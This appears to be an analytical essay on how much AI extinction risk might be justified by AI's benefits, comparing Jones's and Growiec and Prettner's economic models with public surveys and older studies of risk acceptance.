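The ceiling may be less firm than the formula implies. In an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Tom Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and machines that no one could have bought at any price 1,000 years ago. If new products keep arriving, the ceiling may rise. If AI raised it from 7 to 10 in the worked example, unlimited wealth would justify a 40% risk instead of 14%.

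Nobody has measured the curvature that applies to extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reports that most estimates for individuals are above 1. But these come from ordinary economic behaviour, and Growiec and Prettner warn that people's willingness to risk extinction may follow a different pattern. The best argument against log utility may be that, in Jones's model, it would justify any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

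### Growth without AI

The worked example assumes that people who refuse the gamble stay at today's living standards forever. Their living standards would probably rise anyway, which makes refusal more attractive than the example suggests.

Jones allowed for it in a second model, where the planner faces a single extinction risk at the moment of adopting AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and life expectancy either stays the same or doubles. The planner also gives less weight to benefits the further off they are, which economists call discounting. The break-even risks are:

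| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption, doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption justifies a 7.1% risk, half the 14% in the worked example. People who refuse the AI still become rich, so the AI only brings that wealth forward. With a curvature of 3, the justified risk falls to a third of what it was.

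Houlden added the same 2% growth to Jones's first model, so that living standards keep rising after the planner switches the AI off. With almost-log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly extinction risk, the optimal period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk fell from about 31% to 14%. In another case, the planner no longer used the AI at all. The added 2% mattered less where AI made the economy grow much faster than 10% a year.

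Houlden also considered a six-month pause that delays AI growth of 30% a year but lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Under most of his assumptions, the loss from the delay outweighed the benefit of the added safety. The pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and the planner either cared a great deal about the future or got the larger cut in risk. The largest gain was 3.27% of the total value of the future. Houlden assumed that the pause would make AI safer, which he thinks would in practice require investment in safety research during the pause. His results on the best length of a pause are less reliable, because in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. With the corrected code, a pause is better in some cases where it originally was not.

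### Why added years need not hit the ceiling

Longer life raises the break-even risk so much because the planner measures both the loss from extinction and the gain from better medicine in years of life, and the thousandth added year can be as good as the first. The planner also counts a death from cancer the same as a death caused by AI, so a large enough fall in ordinary deaths can offset a large extinction risk.

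The worked example gives a justifiable risk of 50% for a doubling of life, while Jones's figures are below 31% when curvature is 2 or 3. The difference comes from discounting. In his second model, a life expectancy of 100 years has the same total value as 50 undiscounted years, and one of 200 years has the same value as about 67. Going from 50 to 67 justifies a risk of 25%, and the extra consumption accounts for the rest of his figures.

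Discounting therefore limits the risk that added years could justify too, though the limit is much higher. If nobody ever died in Jones's model, the discounted total would be 100 years, which would justify a 50% risk before counting any extra wealth. Without discounting, endless life would justify any risk short of certainty. The limit would be lower for someone who expected to tire of life after 150 years.

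By this calculation, the wealth in Kruger's scenario would not justify a 10% risk of extinction when curvature is 2 or more, but the promised long life easily would. Anyone who believes that promise and still rejects a 10% risk must value added years less than Jones's planner does, or disagree with some other premise of the model.

Jones's model probably exaggerates the gain by assuming that people die at the same rate at every age, so that a newborn and a 90-year-old can each expect another 100 years, or 200 with AI. The risk of dying actually rises steeply with age, so halving it at every age would add far less than a century to most lives, and AI would have to slow ageing to double everyone's life expectancy.

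### How much a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner find a much lower break-even risk. The main case in the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes a utility curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year and an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. In this case, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With log utility and the same rates, the limit is 45%.

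Growiec and Prettner's planner is more cautious than Jones's because the two papers value life very differently, even though its lower curvature (1.5 rather than 2) should make it bolder. Jones sets the value of a year of life directly, at six years of consumption. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the value depends on how far consumption is above a minimum level at which life has no value. Their published limits imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, a year of life is worth around 430 years of consumption, and people are so close to the ceiling on utility that even 30% growth adds almost nothing.

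Replacing the 430 with Jones's six, with the rest of their main case unchanged, raises the break-even risk from 0.28% to about 16%. A planner who put the higher value on life would refuse many dangers that people accept every day, such as driving to work. The 0.28% is therefore weak support for the view that ordinary caution rules out all but the tiniest risks.

Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption is also uncertain. In a later paper he puts American consumption per person at $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With that value, the 50-fold rise in the worked example justifies a risk of 18% at a curvature of 2, compared with 14% before. Estimates of the value of life also come mostly from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay people want for a slightly more dangerous job. Those choices are weak evidence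 of how people would weigh a 10% chance of death, let alone of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a catastrophe that comes late. In their main case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover. This result is nearly the same as the 0.28% limit, because at a 3% discount rate, losing everything in 196 years counts for 0.28% as much as losing it today. If the danger instead builds up steadily as the economy grows, the planner never chooses AI in the main case.

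### Extinction and the deaths of individuals

Extinction can be given a value of 0, because any scale needs a zero, but it is questionable to base the distance between 0 and present life on what individuals would pay to avoid their own deaths. Jones points out that in his model, the certain death of 10% of the population counts as no worse than a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people would see the two as different, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

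One reason to distinguish individual mortality from extinction risk is that survivors can have children. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes this in a model of how people weigh the future. Having children can offset some or all of the effect of individual mortality on this weighting, but not the effect of extinction risk.

Suppose extinction is twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also ends humanity's future. In the worked example, the loss from extinction then rises from 6 to 12. With a curvature of 2, the break-even risk falls from 14% to 8% for a 50-fold rise in consumption, and from 50% to 33% for a doubling of life.

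### Counting future generations

Extinction also prevents all later lives. Whether counting those lives lowers the break-even risk depends on how much AI would improve them.

Suppose first that AI doubles the lives of people alive today and does nothing for anyone born later. If we give later generations no weight, the break-even risk is 50%. If their lives together are worth as much as those of everyone alive now, the break-even risk falls to 33%, and if they are worth 98 times as much, it falls to 1%. So a person who cares about a long human future should accept very little risk for a benefit that goes only to people alive today.

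Future people would probably share in the wealth, but ordinary growth would make them rich anyway. When Jones gave the future more weight and left life expectancy unchanged, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with a curvature of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a curvature of 3. With no discounting, it falls to zero, because the planner would be risking an endless future for wealth that growth would eventually bring.

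The result reverses if every later generation also lives to 200. If the planner gives the future the same greater weight, Jones's break-even risk then rises above 90%. With fewer deaths and the same birth rate, the population grows faster forever, and the discounted total of future years lived becomes 11 times larger. Jones shows that a large risk can be justified even without this faster growth. If the same number of people are born each year and nothing is discounted, doubling their lifespans doubles the total years lived and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

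Both calculations assume total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. On that view, a world with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good. Someone who cares about how well people live, not how many there are, would not count the larger population as a benefit.

Houlden also mentions a well-known difficulty with maximising expected welfare. A planner who accepts a 50% risk of extinction to slightly more than double welfare should accept the same offer again if humanity survives. The chance that anyone survives ten such gambles is less than one in a thousand, yet accepting an eleventh would still maximise expected welfare. Many people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

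### One planner and known odds

Modeling a planner with a single set of values hides disagreement among the people who would bear the risk. With a curvature of 2, a 50-fold rise in consumption justifies a 14% risk for someone who consumes the American average, 28% for someone who consumes half the average, and 7% for someone who consumes twice the average. Jones suggests in SIEPR's article that poorer countries may accept more risk from AI than rich ones for this reason.

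The formula fails for the very poor. With a curvature of 2, it gives life zero value when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, and a negative value below that. Many people live on less and clearly want to go on living, so Jones's model is a poor guide to how much risk they would accept.

In practice there may be no planner. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies would make the decision, possibly under pressure from rivals, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks. Jones makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. If log utility describes the founders of AI companies, and a curvature of 2 or 3 describes everyone else, the founders could sincerely favor a bet that most people would consider terrible.

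The planner also knows the odds exactly. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet with log utility the planner would run AI for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2%. In a single gamble, a planner who goes by averages treats an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk the same as a known 10% risk. A person who dislikes not knowing the odds might accept the known risk but refuse the uncertain one.

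Finally, the models include no extinction risk in the world without AI. If that world had a 5% chance of ending in some other way, such as an engineered pandemic, and a successful AI would remove that danger, the break-even risk for a 50-fold rise would go from 14% to 18% with a curvature of 2. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI could help by designing vaccines, but point out that it could also help someone design a pathogen. They consider the other dangers far smaller than the danger from AI.

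### What it would be worth paying to avoid the risk

Economists can also ask how much society should give up to remove the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a risky AI with one that is certain to bring abundance. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up 25% to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later.

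These payments are less of a sacrifice than they seem. When consumption grows by 30% a year, living on an eighth of it puts people about seven years behind. Becoming very rich seven years later is a modest sacrifice for removing a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. The calculation assumes that the money removes the danger completely, so it gives an upper limit on what safety could be worth, not a sensible budget for safety research.

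Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated how much spending is justified given how well it works. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. Jones then assumed that no amount of money could remove more than half of a 1% extinction risk, and that spending an entire year's output would only lower it to 0.75%. Even under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, counting only the lives of people alive today. By comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

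Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with values drawn at random, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. When Jones added concern for a future population as large as today's, the average rose to 18.4%. The results varied widely. In a third of the runs that counted only people alive today, the best amount was zero, either because the risk was small or because spending did little to reduce it.

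## What people have answered about AI

At least three surveys have asked people to weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against the benefits of AI. Adam Kruger ran an online vote. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports results from a survey that Noetel and his colleagues ran in Australia. *Quick polls on AGI doom* is an informal poll on a discussion forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

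| | Kruger's vote | Noetel | *Quick polls on AGI doom* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 10% | 1% | Respondents name their own limit |
| Catastrophe | Every human dies | A "catastrophic risk" | Whatever the respondent counts as doom |
| Benefit | No disease, lives of any length, vast wealth | A solution to climate change and 20 more years of life | Left to the respondent |
| Respondents | Visitors to a web page | 933 Australians | Five to seven forum readers |
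| Result | No public tally known | Half would refuse | Median limit of 1% |

Respondents in Kruger and the forum poll all answered the same question, and Noetel reports no comparison between people who read about different benefits or different beneficiaries. These results therefore can't show whether people would accept more risk from AI for a bigger benefit, or whether it matters who benefits.

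### A 1% risk for 20 more years of life

Half of the Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. This is the best direct evidence of the three because the survey named specific benefits and had a reasonably large sample. The researchers compiled the technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

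With a random sample of 933 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Noetel does not explain in his article how the team recruited respondents, so the real uncertainty could be larger. It is also unclear how bad a catastrophe the respondents had in mind. Noetel writes that experts fear AI could enable or create biological weapons or nuclear strikes, which might kill many people without killing everyone.

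Someone who refuses this offer is extremely cautious by the standards of the formal models. In the earlier worked example, the remaining life of a person with 40 years left is worth 6. Twenty more years of the same quality would raise that to 9, so the break-even risk of extinction is (9 − 6) / 9, or 33%, before counting any benefit to the climate. This person would refuse a 1% risk only if they considered extinction about 50 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

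Some people may well see it that way. Others may refuse to trade at any odds, or may not believe the 1% figure, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

Respondents held AI to a far stricter standard when the question mentioned no benefit. In the same survey, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death per commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, so a 1% risk is 300,000 times higher. If all 933 people answered both questions, at least 44% expected AI to be at least as safe as flying but did not refuse the 1% risk.

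Those people's answers may be consistent. Passengers face the risk of flying on every ordinary trip, while the survey offered a single gamble with an enormous reward, and some of those who did not refuse it may have been unsure. But the two results are a good reason not to treat a general demand for safety as a person's maximum acceptable risk. The airline standard would put nearly everyone's limit at a tiny fraction of 1%, but about half the sample did not rule out a 1% risk when there was something to gain.

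Eighty percent of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%.

### A handful of forum readers

*Quick polls on AGI doom* asked what probability of doom would make it unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work. The median answer was 1%. Only five to seven people answered this question, and the person who ran the poll doubted that the results meant much.

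Respondents also had to decide for themselves what the benefits would be. The poll listed considerations such as whether a good outcome would let people live indefinitely, whether it could end factory farming, and how much safer AGI would become if developers paused for years or decades.

They may also have meant different things by "doom." About 80% of the 21 people who answered an earlier question did not count disempowerment as doom. One participant who did count it would accept up to an 80% chance of doom to develop AGI. They expected that an AI in control of humanity would probably still help solve poverty and ageing, so most of the "doom" they were prepared to risk would leave people alive and possibly better off. Another reader rejected the question, comparing it to asking what percentage of the world's population one is willing to kill.

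### Pausing or continuing

In September 2026, the news outlet Politico published a poll that asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and the other 21% chose neither.

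The lead for a pause is clear, given the margin of error of 2.2 points. But the question included no odds and no description of the benefits. The first option also combined two opinions. Someone who fears the next version of AI but finds today's disappointing may have hesitated to call today's AI good enough. The question also had no option to continue more slowly. That option might have been popular, since CBS News reported from a poll that same month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

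Public First also asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These figures don't show how many of those people still wanted development to continue despite the danger they saw.

The published totals do not show how many people in the poll knowingly accepted a moderate risk to humanity for the sake of AI's benefits. It could be nobody or nearly a third. At least a moderate risk was seen by 63%, and only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. However, all of them could be among the 21% who chose neither option, and everyone who wanted to continue could be among the 37% who did not see a moderate risk. Public First could find out by counting how people at each level of perceived risk answered the question about a pause.

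Political loyalties may also have affected the answers. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of those who voted for Donald Trump, who has played down the danger. The gap was smaller on the risk itself, which 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters called at least moderate, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. A respondent who suspects marketing may not accept the odds in a trade-off question, even for the sake of argument.

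The news article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) made the poll's results sound more dramatic than they were. A person can call a risk moderate without being terrified, and can still want the technology.

### Benefits and dangers rated separately

Pollsters often ask people to rate AI's benefits and dangers one at a time. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, 2,000 American adults read a description of superhuman AI, or superintelligence, and then rated possible reasons for and against developing it. The firm contacted people by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

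Sixty-seven percent of respondents said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. At least 33% must have given both answers. Because these people saw good reasons on both sides, their answers to a trade-off question would be especially informative, but the pollsters did not ask them which reason was stronger or give any odds.

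23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, and between 22% and 24% said the same of each of the other five dangers, including loss of control and concentration of power. Some respondents probably misread the question, since these percentages are so similar and "bad reason not to develop" is close to a double negative. Some may also believe that the benefits matter more than the risk of extinction, or that extinction is too far-fetched to consider.

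Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% thought extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. Better-informed people may worry more, but part of the gap may also come from people who clicked through the survey without reading it, since they would tend to fail the quiz and give scattered ratings.

People can also rate lesser dangers of AI more negatively than the destruction of humanity. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 participants judged statements about what AI might do within ten years. They separately rated how likely, how risky and how beneficial each one was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. At least eleven statements got a more negative overall rating than "destroys humanity", including that AI knows people's secrets and that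 it leads to personal loneliness.

Very few people would choose the end of humanity over loneliness. Participants probably felt little about extinction because they thought it impossible, and more about loneliness because they could imagine it happening to them. Choosing between the two would have forced them to compare how bad each would be. If people react this mildly to "extinction" in a trade-off question, some of those who accept the gamble may not have grasped what they are risking.

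The University of Wisconsin–Madison asked Americans about statements that sound more like a trade. Given the potential benefits, 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI. Almost half (49.5%) disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, so they have no absolute objection to it. But neither statement mentions a danger, and a respondent who thinks of AI as translation apps and better weather forecasts can support creating it without accepting any risk of extinction.

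Questions about superintelligence get much more negative answers. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports surveys of a few hundred Americans each, run through a paid online polling service. 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. For AI that improves itself, which many researchers see as the likely route to superintelligence, the figures were 12% and 69%.

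A low stated risk and a concrete reward might win over a large part of the public, but comparing that 6% with the Australian survey, in which about half did not refuse, can't establish this. The two surveys differ in country, sample and wording, and the Australian question was about catastrophic risk, while the American one asked for a general opinion of the technology. To test the idea, a researcher could randomly give half of one sample the odds and the benefits, and ask the other half only whether building superintelligence is a good idea.

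### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The choice experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, comes closer to a trade because respondents had to choose. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using quotas to match each national sample to the population in age, gender and education.

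Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to promote innovation or to protect public safety, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. They made these choices for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, an effect about four times as large as that of either other feature. The two aims appeared about equally often and people had to choose one proposal from each pair, so they chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%. Because the features varied at random, the stated aim must have caused this clear but moderate preference.

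The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on technology-driven growth. Across the seven countries, respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. If the people who make decisions about AI mostly come from this group, they may take somewhat more risk than the public would like.

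These results don't show the maximum risk respondents would accept, because Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals stated no probabilities. "Innovation" is much vaguer than a cure for cancer, and the dangers respondents read about, such as job losses and surveillance, are far less severe than extinction. So a person could choose safety over innovation every time and still accept a 5% extinction risk for a large enough reward.

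### Changing what people have just heard

In other experiments, researchers vary what people read about AI before they answer. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms.

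The random assignment shows that messages can change how much people worry. But greater worry does not imply a lower maximum acceptable risk. Suppose someone would accept up to a 5% chance of extinction in return for an end to disease. If a headline raises their estimate of the danger from 2% to 8%, they will turn against AI even though their limit is still 5%. To detect a change in the limit, the researcher would have to state the odds after showing the headlines.

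Estimates of the danger can change quickly, at least among people new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the Harvard talk, which lasted about an hour including discussion and questions. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because attendees chose from wide ranges and the median moved up to the next one. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

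Of the 15 attendees who had heard little about the topic before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The organisers had no comparison group who had not heard the talk, and some attendees may have felt they ought to be more worried after hearing a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone. Still, if an hour-long talk can change newcomers' estimates this much, a poll that leaves people to guess the odds will partly measure what they have heard about AI lately.

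### Risk-takers and support for AI

People who are more willing to take risks are more favourable to AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a daily survey in which respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." They also rate their willingness to take risks from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"). Each additional point of willingness was associated with a 0.203-point increase in agreement (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218), or about two points across the whole risk scale.

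The correlation between boldness and support for AI doesn't show that bold people support AI because they mind its dangers less. Researchers can't randomly assign boldness, and bold and timid people differ in other ways that could explain the result. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 66% of those who were happy for superhuman AI to go ahead under current conditions were men, 39% were aged 18 to 34, and 22% worked in technology. If young men also tend to call themselves risk-takers, age and sex could produce much of the correlation even if boldness had no effect.

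Bold people may also support AI because they think it is unlikely to do harm, rather than because they accept more danger. And some people choose high numbers on every scale, which would create a correlation between answers to almost any two rating questions. A fixed-odds question would at least remove the difference in beliefs, provided that respondents believed the stated risk. If risk-takers accepted a 5% extinction risk more often than cautious people offered the same terms, that would be better evidence that they tolerate more risk.

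Even then, the general question may be a poor guide to how people feel about extinction risk. Respondents rate themselves, and many probably think of investments, sports or changing jobs, where they bear most of the consequences. Someone who enjoys risking their own savings may be unwilling to risk the lives of other people's children.

### What these answers imply about the highest acceptable risk

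Only the Australian survey gives a usable limit on acceptable risk for more than a handful of people. About half the respondents have a maximum acceptable risk below 1% for the two benefits on offer, so the median is at most about 1% and could be far lower. Because the question fixed the odds, the answers do not show the highest risk the other respondents would accept, so an average cannot be calculated.

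This upper limit probably applies to extinction too. A person who refuses a 1% chance of a disaster that kills many people should also refuse a 1% chance of one that kills everybody. People who accept the first might still refuse the second, so the median may be lower for extinction than for catastrophe.

The result also implies that, if the respondents are consistent, no more than about half of them would accept a 10% risk for the same two benefits. This limit doesn't apply to Kruger's vote, because he offers much more in return. Some people who refuse a 1% risk for 20 extra years might accept a 10% risk for a life of any length without disease.

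The Politico poll and the others that let people assume their own odds of extinction do not establish a comparable limit for Americans, because two people who both favour a pause may disagree about how likely extinction is as well as how much risk they would accept.

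## How the kind and size of the benefit matter

Someone who refuses a 1% risk of extinction for 20 more years of life might accept it for 100 more years, or for a cure for a sick child. To learn why, a researcher has to separate the size of a benefit from how much people want it and whether they believe it will happen. A cure for every disease, for example, would save far more lives than a cure for cancer, but some people may find it less credible, and others may worry about overcrowding if nobody dies of illness.

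| What may affect the answer | What a respondent might think | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "Curing everything would save many more people" | Vary the size of the benefit at random |
| Desire | "I don't want to live to 200" | Offer the benefit with no risk attached |
| Belief | "No machine will ever cure everything" | Ask how likely the benefit is if humanity survives |

The three surveys on AI trade-offs did not vary the benefit, so the evidence on how its size matters comes mostly from familiar technologies such as cars and X-rays. The evidence on whether people want the benefits and believe AI will deliver them comes from polls in which nobody had to accept a risk.

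### Starr's rule

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr suggested that the risk of death a society accepts from a technology rises roughly with the third power of its benefit, so doubling the benefit raises the accepted risk about eightfold. He compared death rates with estimates of benefits in money rather than surveying people, and assumed that past accident records show what risks people are willing to accept.

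Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, traced the rule to two comparisons. Accident rates among miners rose with roughly the cube of their wages, and Starr saw a similar pattern across activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. When Otway and Cohen reworked his data, they got very different powers:

| Data | Power of the benefit | Rise in accepted risk if the benefit doubles |
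|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | 3 | 8-fold |
| Miners' pay above a basic wage | About 1 | 2-fold |
| Risks people choose | 1.8 | 3.5-fold |
| Risks imposed on people | About 6 | 64-fold |

The result for miners changed because much of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work that people in safe jobs are also paid for. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that work, risk rose only in proportion to the extra pay. The sixth power for imposed risks is based on just three data points. Starr had a fourth, natural hazards, but he placed it on the graph arbitrarily because natural hazards bring no benefit.

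The rule is also very sensitive to how an analyst prices the benefit. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, based on how much the economy might shrink without it. Otway and Cohen point out that the output of the utility industry would suggest only about $100. Under a third-power rule, that tenfold difference changes the accepted risk by a factor of a thousand, and nobody could price the end of all disease to within a factor of ten.

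Starr's rule also can't extend to risks as large as those in Kruger's vote. If someone would accept a 1% risk of extinction for 20 more years of life, the rule implies they would accept 8% for 40 years and an impossible 125% for 100 years.

A deeper problem is that accident records include all the risks people ran, even risks they didn't know about or approve of. Otway and Cohen thought the benefits people see in an activity were clearly related to the downsides they tolerate, but doubted that any simple formula could describe the relationship.

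### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's idea by surveying 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the method and reports a repeat of it with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013.

The participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and ignored the risks, while others rated the risk of death and ignored the benefits. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with 20 times the benefit got 200. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. If they judged it too high, they wrote how many times safer the item would have to be.

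The researchers calculated the acceptable risk by dividing the perceived risk by this factor. In 2013, for instance, the people who rated risks gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 / 7.9, or 6.3.

In 1978, items with greater benefits tended to have higher acceptable risks. The correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly, was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Squaring these figures shows that about 18% of the variation in acceptable risk went along with benefit in the first group and 10% in the second. This tendency was much looser than a third-power law. With only 30 items, a correlation has to be above about 0.36 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the 0.31 was weak evidence even then.

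The tendency disappeared in 2013, when the two correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. The 2013 participants ranked the 30 items in nearly the same order as the 1978 group, with correlations of 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk, but they were much more content with present dangers. In 1978, half of all judgments were that an item should be safer, compared with 26% in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber think that many of the technologies have become safer, and that the League's members may have been stricter than most people.

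The method itself may also have hidden a link between benefit and acceptable risk. When participants called the present risk acceptable, as they did in two-thirds of the judgments in 2013, their acceptable risk equaled the risk they perceived, whatever the benefit. Handguns had the highest perceived risk and a low benefit, yet their acceptable risk came out about six times that of vaccinations, which had the third-highest benefit. Few people would say that handguns should be allowed to be riskier than vaccines. The instructions said that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action such as legislation, so some participants may have called the risk of handguns acceptable because they opposed gun control. Others may just have been tired, since the survey took about 90 minutes and paid $3, and choosing "acceptable" let them skip a follow-up question.

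Even a perfect replication would leave the effect of size uncertain, because neither survey varied the benefit of one technology while keeping everything else the same. Items such as railways and skiing differ in much more than their benefits. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) used the same 30 items and found that experts' ratings of risk closely followed the number of deaths each year. The ratings of students and League members depended much more on how much they dreaded a danger, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and how many people might die in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, more than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths in such a year.

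An AI that might kill everyone would presumably score near the top for both dread and deadliness, so people might want a much larger benefit in return than their attitudes to railways or X-rays suggest.

### Cancer or every disease

People's answers sometimes hardly change when the amount at stake changes greatly, which economists call insensitivity to scope. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

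One explanation is that people value a mental image, such as a single bird covered in oil, which stays the same whatever the number of birds. But the questionnaire's three versions also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so respondents may reasonably have concluded that the loss was small in every version. Many other surveys find that people will pay more for a larger benefit, though the increase is often much less than proportional.

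The same thing could happen with cures. "Cure cancer" may make someone think of a relative recovering in hospital, and "cure every disease" may bring to mind the same relative and arouse the same enthusiasm. Suppose that a person has 40 years left to live, as in the earlier worked example, and that curing cancer would add three years to the average life while curing every disease would add 40. The break-even risk would be 7% for the first and 50% for the second. Someone who weighs added years as the model does should therefore accept a much higher risk for the second, while someone who is insensitive to scope would accept about the same risk for both.

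However, a researcher could easily mistake a sensible respondent for one who ignores the size of the benefit. A person with limits of 7% and 50% would say yes to both cures at a 1% risk and no to both at 60%. Only a risk between the two limits, such as 20%, would reveal the difference, so researchers should test several levels of risk before concluding that people ignore size. For wealth, giving the same answer for smaller and larger gains could be reasonable at any level of risk, because the value of extra consumption may have a ceiling.

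The closest evidence on AI comes from a Bryson Gillette poll that described two levels of AI to respondents. 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts. Only 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death, by far the larger benefit, was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad reason.

People's greater wariness of superhuman AI probably explains little of the drop, because the rating for competing with other countries, which was on both lists of reasons, hardly changed (60% for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI). It seems more likely that many people don't want an end to ageing and death, or don't believe in one. The drop was largest among those who knew most about what AI can already do (from 91% to 55%) and smallest among those who knew least (from 68% to 55%).

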